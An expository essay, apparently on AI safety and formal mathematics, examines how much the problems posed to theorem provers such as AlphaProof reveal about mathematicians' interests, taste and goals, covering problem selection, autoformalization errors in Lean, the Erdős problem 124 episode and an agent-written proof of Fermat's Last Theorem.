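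When the options are clearer, the method can extract more than a literal reading would. An instruction to a robot such as "Do not go into the water" is compatible with standing still, but Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Similarly, if someone poses a theorem for odd numbers only, the even case is probably false, already known or too easy, since otherwise they would have posed the stronger theorem. The type of request is informative too, because a person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it in some gentler way. A company that pays for a formal proof of one component and only tests the rest probably thinks a failure in that component would do the most damage.

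*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a chooser who is closer to the author of a specification. Alice, an engineer, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, so a robot that follows her reward literally may later drive through it. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants, assuming she chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Those places contained no lava, so every possible penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Her reward function therefore carries no information about lava, and a robot that accounts for this can avoid it. In simulations with no lava in the training map and 5% lava in the test maps, robots that used the method and planned for the worst case entered lava less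 often than robots that followed the reward literally. The same caution would also keep a robot away from something unfamiliar but good, such as a pot of gold.

Someone who writes a formal specification for a program roughly fits this description, because they have certain uses in mind and want a program that works well in them. If they require a sorting program to return its items in order but forget to require that it keep all of them, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A learner using inverse reward design would keep open the possibility that the items matter, but it would have to know which uses the writer had considered, and the formal text doesn't include that. The method also assumes that the writer's errors are random. People who write specifications probably share blind spots, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

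Someone who poses a pure mathematics problem fits the description much less well, since they aren't choosing a reward to produce some behaviour they want. Developers who select training problems for a prover fit it better, but applying the method to their selection would mostly show that they want a prover that does well on certain tests. Almost every developer wants that, so learning it reveals little.

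A third approach requires no deliberate communication. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of a room where Alice has been walking about, it can infer that she has probably been taking care not to break it. The algorithm considers the paths Alice could have taken and looks for preferences that make the room's present state likely. In one test, a robot given no task found two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and picked more.

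A shared library of theorems is more like that room than like a message. Many people have spent years adding what they found worth the effort to Mathlib, though nobody wrote it to tell a machine what mathematicians like. *Thoughts on Human Models* cites the work by Shah and colleagues in its discussion of implicit human models.

The method requires knowledge of how the world works, as its failures show. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot concluded that she didn't care about it and broke it on the way to its own destination. A learner could make the same mistake about a gap in Mathlib, such as the missing plane geometry. To avoid it, the learner would have to know how much work each theorem takes to formalize.

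The method's results also depend on how long the learner assumes people have been acting. When Shah and colleagues had the algorithm assume that Alice had been active for much longer than she had, it inferred that she didn't want apples much, because she had collected only two. Similarly, a learner that assumed Mathlib's contributors had been working for a century would wrongly infer that they cared little about the areas they hadn't finished. The method also misses things people value but never had to arrange, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, an example Shah and colleagues give.

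### Where the bits for useful behaviour come from

Rohin Shah, the first author of that paper, has used a counting argument against the proposal to keep human models out of AI systems. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. Picking one behaviour out of a million takes about 20 bits, and a useful general system would have to pick from vastly more. In a comment on *Thoughts on Human Models*, Shah argued that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. Such a system would have a very good model of people, so it would have the problems that Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant wanted to avoid, while a system with fewer bits would be less useful.

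In the conversation *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Shah mainly argued that the amount of human modelling depends mostly on the task a system has to do, and less on where its feedback comes from. He accepted that the kind of feedback matters in some fields. Feedback on results alone can be nearly independent of people, but feedback on how a system reached its results brings in information about the people giving it. He guessed that adding this second kind of feedback would increase the human information tenfold in physics, a number he said he had made up, but by perhaps 1% in sales or marketing, because those tasks already involve so much information about people.

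By this standard, a proof checker gives feedback on results whether the theorem is about prime numbers or a drug pump, so any difference in human content comes from the questions.

Shah's argument has one exception, because the bits don't all have to be in the weights. If a person wants one particular theorem out of a million candidates, writing it down supplies the 20 bits at the time of use, and the prover needs no prior information about who might want it or why. Kumar and Garrabrant called for something similar, with people, or systems that don't model people, turning useful tasks into well-specified ones. This works as long as people can write down everything that matters to them about the result. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit specifications usually leave something out, and a prover with no information about people can't supply what is missing.

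## Choosing which problems to pose

How much a set of problems can convey about people depends on who chose it and what alternatives they had. The human-chosen problems that provers attempt come mostly from competitions, collections that developers assemble for training, and lists of open conjectures. The people who chose them had different purposes in each case, and many weren't thinking about AI.

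### Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems a year for school students. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each participating country except the host can propose up to six problems, with solutions. The hosts appoint a committee to draw up a shortlist. The Jury, made up of the national team leaders and a chair, then picks the six by majority vote. Proposals should cover various fields of pre-university mathematics and vary in difficulty. They must be new, so a leader who recognises a shortlisted problem has to tell the Jury.

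The exam's format narrows the choice further. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems and may use only writing and drawing instruments. They read the problems in their own languages and can ask about the wording only in the first half hour. The regulations don't limit the length of a problem, but short statements have an advantage because a problem that needed a page of definitions would be hard to translate and would use up exam time.

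Custom determines which subjects Olympiad problems cover. According to the encyclopedia article *International Mathematical Olympiad*, the competition has no official syllabus, but its problems broadly belong to geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics, and contestants need no calculus. A learner that saw only these problems would get a poor picture of people's interests, because far more people study calculus than Olympiad combinatorics. The novelty rule distorts the picture further by excluding the theorems that mathematicians admire most, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, because they are already well known.

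The problems convey a taste for statements that are easy to understand and have a short solution that is hard to find. The *ISC procedures and policies* of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition, describe a similar taste. A committee grades each candidate task on its difficulty, how creative the expected solution is, and how unusual the task is. A standard solution counts strongly against a task, but a familiar type of task can still be accepted. If the IMO's Jury has similar priorities, a formal statement leaves out what the Jury cares about most, which is the solution. A prover may also solve the problem in a different and duller way than the one the Jury liked.

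The IMO keeps each shortlist secret until the next year's Olympiad is over, after which the chosen problems can be compared with the rejected ones. If a shortlist has 30 problems, there are 593,775 ways to choose six, so one year's choice can carry at most about 19 bits of information. Some of that information reflects the need to balance difficulty more than the Jury's taste, since the IMO says that problems 1 and 4 are usually meant to be the most accessible and problems 3 and 6 the hardest. A prover trained only on past papers gets less information because its training data leaves out the rejected problems.

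The organisers' goals are even harder to recover. The goals listed in the regulations include discovering gifted young people and fostering friendly relations among mathematicians of all countries, and nobody could infer either from a formal statement about divisors.

### Problems for training

Developers who assemble training problems need some that their prover can almost solve. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, explained why such problems are harder to find in mathematics than in games. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its practice gets harder as it improves. A prover has no opponent, and when a statement is too hard, it has no obvious way to come up with an easier one.

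Their answer was to give a language model with 774 million parameters many statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. After each round of attempts, they retrained it on the proofs that Lean accepted, a method called expert iteration. The model still relied on human work, because it had first been trained on web text, mathematical writing and human proofs from Mathlib, and the Mathlib proofs stayed in the training data in every round.

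The full set of questions had the following composition.

| Source | Statements | Share of statements | Share of attempts in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | About 25,000 | 81% | 75% |
| Inequalities written by a program | 5,600 | 18% | 17% |
| Exercises that people formalized by hand | 327 | 1% | 8% |

The inequalities tested the method most clearly, because the developers could control their difficulty. A program built them by combining well-known results, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, up to six layers deep. The developers supplied proofs for 100 separate easy examples, all one layer deep. After several rounds, the model had proved six of the deepest statements, although nobody had shown it a proof of that depth. When the developers let the model keep searching without retraining it, it proved none of them.

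These inequalities were useful, whether or not anyone cared about them, because some were only slightly harder than the ones the model could already prove. Even a set of problems that people have chosen carefully can lack such problems. The model eventually proved only 100 of the 327 hand-formalized exercises, which Polu and colleagues took as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. The other 227 gave it no proofs to learn from.

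Human selection had more effect on which kind of mathematics the model got better at. With one attempt per problem, the starting model solved 25.9% of the MiniF2F test problems, which come from competitions. Expert iteration on Mathlib's statements alone raised this to 27.2%, and the full set raised it to 29.6%. On Mathlib theorems held back for testing, the full set gave no advantage (62.9%, against 63.0% for Mathlib alone). The added questions seem to have shifted the model's improvement slightly towards competition mathematics, though the inequalities may account for part of the gain.

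Of the 327 exercises, 302 came from two textbooks for school students preparing for contests, so they reflect some of the textbook authors' taste in teaching problems. The developers chose the exercises to improve the model's score on MiniF2F, and had it attempt each one eight times per round instead of once. An observer who saw only the table could guess this goal from the last row, where 1% of the statements receive 8% of the attempts. But this goal concerns the prover and reveals hardly anything about what the developers want from the rest of the world.

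*FormalML* (2025) studies how well provers fill in the intermediate steps of longer proofs. It extracted 92,815 problems from Mathlib and four other Lean projects, two of which concern the prime number theorem and physics, and used 88,174 of the problems for training. These problems come up partway through a proof, and usually nobody set out to pose them. People's interests determine which areas the problems come from, but the specific problems depend on how each proof proceeds, so they reflect human taste less than the theorems do.

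### The Formal Conjectures repository

People who list open problems usually do so because they want to know the answers. *Formal Conjectures*, a public repository of Lean statements that began in May 2025, collects such problems from many lists. Its main purpose is to test provers, not to train them. The paper describing it, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are solved problems. The rest are supporting statements, mostly checks that the definitions behave as intended.

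| Source | All statements | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 3,424 (45%) | 827 (50%) |
| Encyclopedia of integer sequences | 1,800 (24%) | 190 (12%) |
| Wikipedia | 879 (12%) | 286 (17%) |
| Papers and preprints | 600 (8%) | 133 (8%) |
| Ben Green's list of open problems | 284 (4%) | 98 (6%) |
| Other sources | 572 (8%) | 108 (7%) |

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) looks twice as important in the first column as in the second, because about four fifths of its statements are supporting ones. The number of statements is therefore a misleading measure of what people want to know.

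A statement can have several subject labels, and their distribution is very uneven. Number theory has 4,689 statements (62%), combinatorics 2,372 (31%), algebraic geometry 180 and quantum theory 175. The paper gives two reasons for this imbalance. Many conjectures are hard to state with Mathlib's current definitions, and contributors favoured famous conjectures and Erdős problems. A learner that treated the counts as a measure of mathematicians' interest would therefore wrongly conclude that they care 26 times as much about number theory as about algebraic geometry.

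Half of the open problems therefore reflect the taste of the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Thomas Bloom maintains an online catalogue of more than 1,200 Erdős problems. He hoped that modern techniques would clear up many of the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Where Erdős had been unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* then chose which problems to put into Lean.

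Several AI systems have since used the same list. *LEAP* (2026) took all its Erdős statements from *Formal Conjectures*, and *h1* (2026) compared its prover with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problem instances from that system's evaluation. Treating each of these as new evidence of what mathematicians find interesting would count the same choices repeatedly.

The repository's files also contain information about people that isn't in the Lean statements and that a prover like AlphaProof wouldn't be given. Each statement has a subject code, a description in ordinary language and a label showing whether it is open. Robin Hartshorne's 1974 conjecture about geometric objects called vector bundles, for example, is labeled as an open research problem in algebraic geometry.

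Contributors can also mark a statement as a question, and often do when even the likely answer is uncertain. A conjecture without this mark is weak evidence that people expect it to be true. AlphaProof chooses between trying to prove and disprove a statement with equal probability, so it does not use this evidence.

### Picking targets for AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus combines a general language model, Gemini, with Lean and can also use AlphaProof. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave it all 353 Erdős statements then in the repository, and it solved nine. They also had Gemini translate 492 open OEIS questions into Lean, and the system proved 44. Because the developers attempted everything on each list, their own taste mainly affected which lists they used and hardly affected the choice of individual problems.

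They chose other targets individually. Some team members had the job of identifying problems, as did Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to work with the system. Aarhus University, where he works, says that he looked for "suitable" problems, which probably meant ones that were mathematically interesting and that he thought the system might solve. Of eight problems in algebraic geometry, some were textbook exercises and four were open. The system solved two of those four, including one that had been open for about 15 years.

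One of the targets came from Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures automatically. In 1996 it produced a conjectured bound on the number of leaves in certain trees inside a graph, which AlphaProof Nexus proved. The human choice was the team's decision that this conjecture was worth attempting.

The targets from quantum optics come closest to conveying a practical goal. With the physicist Mario Krenn, the team studied conjectures about whether certain graphs exist. The number of vertices represents the number of particles, and the number of colours represents how many basic states each particle can have. An answer helps show which quantum states physicists can produce with linear optics. But if the formal statement mentions only graphs, a prover trained from scratch could settle the question without learning that anyone wanted to build an optical experiment.

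### Fame and the targets of 2026

Developers of more recent systems have aimed at famous problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous problem of all.

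The number of papers that mention a problem would be a reasonable measure of its fame, but mathematicians mention a conjecture for different reasons. Some are trying to prove it, some assume it to derive other results, and some use it to explain why their topic matters. Prizes also add to a problem's fame. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026) regrets that mathematicians looked on, "amused or even flattered", while a foundation offered money for solving a small list of problems. Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, thinks her profession has often rewarded productivity and reputation more than the substance of the work. A problem's fame is therefore a fairly good sign of mathematicians' interests, but a less reliable sign of their taste.

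The laboratories have said little about how they choose problems. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had tried. According to a comment on Understanding AI, OpenAI's Noam Brown mentioned failed attempts, including on the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI disclosed more figures for a much larger release in October. It had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises statistics on the attempted problems but does not explain how it selected them.

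Readers would learn more about people from the full list of attempted problems than from the list of solved ones. The solved list depends on both what mathematicians cared about and what the model could do, and readers can't separate the two from that list alone.

The research group Epoch AI has been more explicit about *FrontierMath*, its collection of open problems for testing AI. Contributors rate how notable a solution would be, from moderately interesting within a subfield to a major breakthrough. They also estimate how many mathematicians have made serious attempts, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions, especially those of an editorial board, to select the problems. A learner trained on these ratings would receive direct evidence of the contributors' taste, which it would otherwise have to guess from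 the problems.

Giving a trained system a famous problem to solve does not by itself teach it anything about people. In the AlphaProof Nexus runs, AlphaProof only searched for proofs and did not learn from them. AlphaProof can also be run in a mode where it trains on machine-written variants of the problem it is trying to solve. The choice of problem then influences the network, although the network still receives only formal statements.

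Even if developers added every famous conjecture to a prover's training problems, the prover would have little evidence of which ones were famous. The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis contains no sign that generations of mathematicians tried to prove it. Training could provide some evidence of this if many other statements assumed the conjecture, or if the developers made the prover attempt it unusually often.

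General language models can learn more easily which problems are famous. *Formal Conjectures* predicts that new proofs will eventually enter training data. Models trained on text about the 2026 results will probably also be trained on articles about why mathematicians wanted those results, and the articles will convey much more about people than the proofs do.

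## Turning problems into formal statements

Once someone has picked a problem, a person or a program has to translate it into Lean. Mathematicians leave out details that their readers can fill in, but Lean interprets every symbol by fixed rules, so the translator has to settle points that the poser never mentioned. AlphaProof's developers left nearly all of this work to a language model. Researchers call such machine translation autoformalization. How much of the poser's purpose survives the translation depends on its fidelity, meaning whether the formal statement matches what its author or source meant.

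### From a question to a theorem

The first problem of the 2000 Putnam exam takes a positive number A and an endless list of positive numbers x₀, x₁, x₂, … that add up to A. It asks what values the sum of their squares can have. The answer is every number strictly between 0 and A². Hubert and colleagues published AlphaProof's proof of the Lean version, which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

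```
theorem putnam_2000_a1 (A : ℝ) (Apos : A > 0) :
  {S : ℝ | ∃ x : ℕ → ℝ, (∀ j, x j > 0) ∧
    (∑' j, x j) = A ∧ (∑' j, (x j)^2) = S}
  = Set.Ioo 0 (A^2)
```

The part in curly brackets is the set of all values S that some suitable list x produces. `Set.Ioo 0 (A^2)` is the interval from 0 to A² without its endpoints.

Every object in Lean needs a type, and here the translator chose real numbers (ℝ) for the list. Whole numbers would have made the theorem false, because an endless list of positive whole numbers has no finite sum.

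Another implicit assumption in the exam problem is that the list has a sum. Lean gives every infinite sum a value, which by convention is 0 if the series doesn't converge, just as it sets 1/0 to 0. The convention is harmless in this theorem because the sum must equal A, which is positive. AlphaProof's proof even uses the convention to show that the series converges, since A isn't 0.

But if the translator had written A ≥ 0 instead of A > 0, the theorem would be false. In ordinary mathematics the change makes no difference. No list of positive numbers adds up to 0, so when A is 0 there are no possible values, and the interval from 0 to 0 is empty too. But Lean defines a divergent sum such as 1 + 1 + 1 + … as 0. The list 1, 1, 1, … therefore has sum 0, and so do its squares, which puts 0 in the set of possible values but not in the empty interval.

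A Lean theorem has to be a claim, so the translator wrote the answer into the statement. The equals sign means that every value in the interval is possible and that no other value is. If the translator had written only that the sum of squares lies between 0 and A², the theorem would have covered the easier half of the problem. A translator could instead leave a gap for the answer, but then someone has to decide what may fill it. Otherwise a solver could copy the left-hand set into the gap and prove that the set equals itself.

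For the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof's developers, Hubert and colleagues, did leave such gaps. They had Gemini propose 500 answers for each problem that needed one, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each answer in ten minutes of search. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

A single wrong letter can make a problem trivial. When OpenAI published some of its Lean prover's proofs in February 2022, Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, pointed out a typo in one of the statements. The exercise is about two functions, f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a and b are different. The Lean version used f for both, so it gave one function two formulas. Setting x to 0 then shows that a equals b. This contradicts the assumption that they differ, and anything follows from a contradiction. The prover's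 proof was valid, but the exercise no longer tested what it was meant to. Stanislas Polu, one of the prover's developers, replied that student contractors had formalized these statements and that this wasn't the first such mistake. He kept the example and added a footnote.

### How AlphaProof's translator learned

The translator was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the developers trained further on examples containing a problem in ordinary language, an explanation of how to formalize it, and the Lean statement. Experts had formalized about 2,500 problems by hand, from basic algebra to Olympiad level, and had written detailed explanations for about 50 of them. The developers showed these explanations to Gemini and had it write more explanations for the existing translations. Discarding the badly formatted ones left about 7,000 examples.

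They got the rest of the training examples by running the translator on problems that already had a trusted Lean version. It produced many translations of each problem, and a fast version of AlphaProof tried to prove them equivalent to the trusted version. When a proof succeeded, the translation and its explanation were added to the training examples, which eventually numbered about 70,000. The trusted versions were the only source of human judgement about meaning in this process.

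Proving two statements equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing, because any two true statements imply each other and so are equal in Lean. Once someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, it is provably equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. AlphaProof could have accepted an unfaithful translation by proving it and the trusted version separately, if both were easy to prove. This is less likely for hard problems, because a quick search wouldn't prove the trusted version from scratch and would have to find a direct link between the two.

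To measure fidelity, the developers had a panel of about three Lean experts judge one translation of each of 50 Olympiad and 50 Putnam problems. The experts judged 60% of the Olympiad translations correct, including 81.3% in algebra (apparently 13 of 16 problems), 76.9% in number theory (10 of 13) and 33.3% in combinatorics (7 of 21). They judged 64% of the Putnam translations correct, including 72.7% in number theory, 61.9% in algebra and 54.6% in geometry. With samples of 50, each overall figure could easily be off by more than ten percentage points.

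Combinatorics problems often describe a game or procedure in everyday words, and the translator has to build a mathematical model of it because Mathlib has no ready-made definition. Algebra problems are usually close to formal already. If this difference explains the gap in fidelity, translations are likely to be least faithful for the problems that contain the most information about situations outside mathematics.

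### Training on wrong translations

AlphaProof's prover didn't need faithful translations, because it could also learn from disproving a statement. Hubert and colleagues add that wrong translations were often quickly proved or disproved, and sometimes made interesting problems. They generated several translations of each problem so that at least one was likely to be right.

If the 40% error rate on Olympiad problems also applied to the 80 million training statements, 32 million of them would be unfaithful. The number could be lower, because many of the source problems were probably easier. It could also be higher, because the collection grew over the course of the project, while the 40% rate is for the final version of the translator.

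The training results don't help show how many of the translations were accurate. The share of statements that AlphaProof had proved or disproved rose steadily until only a fraction remained undecided, but it would also have risen if many of the translations were wrong. The number of disproofs doesn't measure translation errors either. A statement can be false because the translator dropped a condition, or because the developers inserted a plausible but wrong answer into a faithful translation. And a proof may establish the intended theorem or only a statement that a typo made trivial.

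AlphaProof became very good at mathematics even though many of the problems it trained on probably didn't match what their writers meant. A prover's success in training is therefore no evidence that it learned what the problem writers intended. This weakens one argument that a capable prover must have learned a lot about people, but it doesn't show that the prover learned nothing about them.

Bad translation obscures people's taste and goals more than their interests. The faulty version of the Putnam problem, with A ≥ 0, still shows that somebody studies infinite series, so a learner could recover people's interests from a collection full of such errors. Information about taste is lost more easily, because the wrong statement is usually one that nobody would have bothered to pose. Goals can depend on a single condition. Suppose a poser's purpose shows only in one yes-or-no detail, with both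 versions equally likely, and a translator reverses the detail 10% of the time. One translation then carries about 0.53 bits about the purpose, compared with 1 bit if the translator never reversed it. If the translator reverses it 40% of the time, the figure is about 0.03 bits, although the kernel's verdicts are equally reliable in all three cases.

### When fidelity mattered

The developers treated the 2024 Olympiad differently from the training problems, because people would read the result as a claim about the real exam. Experts formalized the five non-geometry problems by hand as soon as they were released. The judges had told the developers that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements, and less about translation under exam conditions.

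On the first day, the experts failed to formalize problem 5, in which a snail has to cross a board with hidden monsters. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof later solved. The translator failed to correctly formalize problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics, and AlphaProof failed to solve them.

Errors in a public test set are more damaging than errors in training data. Before testing AlphaProof on MiniF2F, its developers corrected statements that were false and statements whose assumptions contradicted each other. They also found mistakes in PutnamBench, a set of Putnam problems in Lean, and its maintainers fixed them. Hubert and colleagues give no error rate for either set. False statements lower scores, while contradictory assumptions raise them because anything can be proved from a contradiction. In a hypothetical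 test of 200 statements, where 4 are false and 6 have contradictory assumptions, a perfect prover could score at most 98%, and a prover that could only spot contradictions would score 3%.

With its largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 99.6% of the corrected MiniF2F test problems. It couldn't have reached that score if even 1% of the statements had been false. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had scored 88.9%, but on the version its developers used, so corrections may account for part of the difference. For this reason, Hubert and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two.

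### Checking a translation

AlphaProof's translations went through several automatic checks. The first was a majority vote among many generated versions. If each version were right 60% of the time and the mistakes were independent, a majority of 80 versions would be right about 96% of the time. But a translator that gets a phrase wrong tends to get it wrong repeatedly, and voting can't correct that.

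In a second check, which the developers call cycle consistency, a model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and the result should match the original problem. This catches missing conditions, but it can miss errors caused by Lean's conventions. A model translating the A ≥ 0 version would probably describe an ordinary infinite sum, and the English version would be true and look right.

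In the third check, AlphaProof briefly tries to prove or disprove the statement. The A ≥ 0 version would probably fail here, because the list 1, 1, 1, … is a counterexample. A surprisingly quick proof is also a warning, since contradictory assumptions make a theorem very easy to prove. This check is less useful for open problems, where nobody knows whether the intended statement is true.

The figures of 60% and 64% were measured after all of these checks and a syntax check, and the experts still rejected more than a third of the translations. The definition checks in *Formal Conjectures* work differently. They can show that a definition of "prime" wrongly excludes 2, but only if someone thinks to test 2.

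These methods mostly apply to one statement at a time. *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, a position paper that argues for formalizing whole theories together, lists evaluation among the field's open challenges. A whole theory has its own definitions, so evaluation can't rely on a familiar word in a statement having its usual meaning.

### A solution to the wrong Erdős problem

A formal statement can match its written source and still miss what the person who posed the problem wanted. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the AI company Harmonic, ran the company's prover, Aristotle, on Erdős problem 124, and it produced a Lean proof within hours.

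The problem starts with several different whole-number bases, each at least 3. The sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases d must be at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most one number from each base, each written with only the digits 0 and 1 in its own base. For example, 17 is 13 + 4, where 13 is 111 in base 3 and 4 is 10 in base 4.

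Erdős asked this in two versions. In the easier one, the last digit can be 1. The harder one allows only higher powers of each base, so the last digit has to be 0, and 17 can't be made. This doesn't settle the harder version, because it is only about large numbers. Aristotle solved the easier version.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, said that the proof and the formal statement were correct for a problem Erdős had posed in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. Erdős and three colleagues had posed the harder version in a 1996 paper. Bloom suggested that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind in 1997 too and written it down wrong. He called this speculation, and noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that they had overlooked it. Terence Tao was more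 definite. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, he said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result called Brown's criterion.

If Erdős did make a slip, he made it before anyone wrote the problem in Lean. The formal statement matched the website, and the website matched the 1997 collections, so translating the Lean back into English would not have revealed the slip. Bloom had to compare the problem with an earlier paper to see what Erdős might have meant, and a prover that receives only the Lean statement cannot make that comparison. The statement alone would also be misleading about mathematicians' taste, because it looks like one they had tried to prove for almost thirty years. Bloom doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously, and said he had just put it on the website and moved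 on.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the problem's page in *Formal Conjectures*, now lists the two versions as separate statements and marks the easier one as solved. Joseph Myers, who had helped judge AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs, said in the Nguyễn discussion that some open problems are much easier as literally stated than their authors intended, and that people can restate them to rule out the easy argument. Each such repair adds information about what the author wanted, but only people who know the intended idea can tell that a repair is needed.

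Problem 728 needed such a repair because Erdős's original wording allowed trivial solutions, and users of the Erdős problems website had to reconstruct what he probably meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof by Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro as the first solution of an Erdős problem that people regarded as fully autonomous. The systems produced the proof in Lean, and Sothanaphan rewrote it in ordinary mathematical language so more people could read it.

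### What people read in the Fermat proof

The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little people need to read when only one statement has to be faithful. Over eleven days in August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude models wrote a proof of about 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics or Lean for the run except the one-line statement of the goal, though the agents used existing human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from two earlier projects on the theorem. People also gave occasional encouragement and instructions about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

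The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, and the agents wrote nearly all of their statements. If one of these statements is false, the kernel will reject any proof of it. A true statement that isn't what the agents meant may still help prove Fermat's theorem, but it can't change the meaning of the final theorem. Anthropic's team used the comparator tool to confirm that the final statement exactly matched the one in a reference file that depends only on Mathlib. They also derived Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from theirs in Lean.

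The agents still had a practical reason to avoid false statements, because trying to prove one wastes time. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. Reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

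That evening a similar error turned up in a lemma about curves whose points can be added. When mathematicians say that two such curves are isomorphic, they usually mean that the match between them preserves addition. The Lean statement required only that it preserve the curves' geometry. Shifting every point by a fixed amount preserves the geometry but not addition, much as adding 1 to every number keeps the number line's shape but turns 2 + 2 = 4 into 3 + 3 = 5. So the lemma was false as written. The agent that had approved it noticed the error only after another agent objected.

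Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, checked the result himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code, ran the standard checking tool, and had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. Those lines matter because Lean lets a file change how it reads notation, and changing the meaning of the power sign could make Fermat's theorem trivial. Buzzard read the roughly 100 lines the agent found and saw that they only defined a convenience tactic.

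Someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true therefore has very little to read, provided they trust the kernel and Mathlib's basic definitions. Using the rest of the proof requires much more reading. The repository contains results named after Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell, but they cover only the cases the argument needs. Its documentation includes a warning not to cite any of them as the general theorem.

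The agents' notes might have explained what each statement was for, but Anthropic removed them before release because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Mathlib's maintainers, who ask contributors to understand everything they submit, can't take the code as it stands. Buzzard, a maintainer, says Mathlib doesn't currently accept reviews by AI, and it already has about 3,000 contributions waiting.

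## What a formal library reveals about mathematicians' taste

Mathlib's maintainers decide which definitions and theorems others can build on, and their decisions affect every formal problem that uses the library. It holds hundreds of thousands of statements that somebody thought worth adding, and three groups of researchers have recently measured what distinguishes them.

### Cheap and expensive questions

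In Lean, the variance of a random quantity X under a probability measure P is written `variance X P`, as the Lean community's *basic probability in mathlib* explains. This expression depends on definitions of expected value, integral and measure. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked up how many layers Lean may have to unfold to fully expand each definition. The median is 7 and the maximum is 60, and the ten deepest definitions all belong to measure theory, the field that deals with integrals and probability. Someone who had to write out all the layers every time would ask very few questions about variance.

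Olympiad geometry, much of which AlphaProof's developers left out, shows what happens when a library lacks definitions. Without a definition of an incircle (the circle that touches all three sides of a triangle from inside), a translator could still have described one as a circle inside the triangle whose centre is equally far from each side. But it would have had to repeat this in every problem that involved an incircle, and the prover would have had no theorems about incircles to use.

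Once a concept has a name, more statements about it follow, and Lean can generate some of them automatically. If a contributor proves a theorem about multiplication and marks it `to_additive`, Lean generates the matching theorem about addition. Li and colleagues found this mark on 13,664 declarations (named items in Lean, such as theorems and definitions). Together with their automatic copies, these make up about 11.6% of the library. The number of theorems about a concept therefore depends partly on how well Lean's tools support it.

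### What Mathlib covers

According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), Mathlib grew from 15,000 lines of code in 2017 to 140,000 two years later, when it had 73 contributors. Its focus on classical mathematics was one thing that attracted users, so its contents reflect the interests of people who already liked that kind of mathematics. In *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), Gangloff analyses a version with 280,657 theorems and counts 237,115 of them as hand-written. Totals for definitions depend on what one includes. Li and colleagues count 48,664, while the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* gives 107,386.

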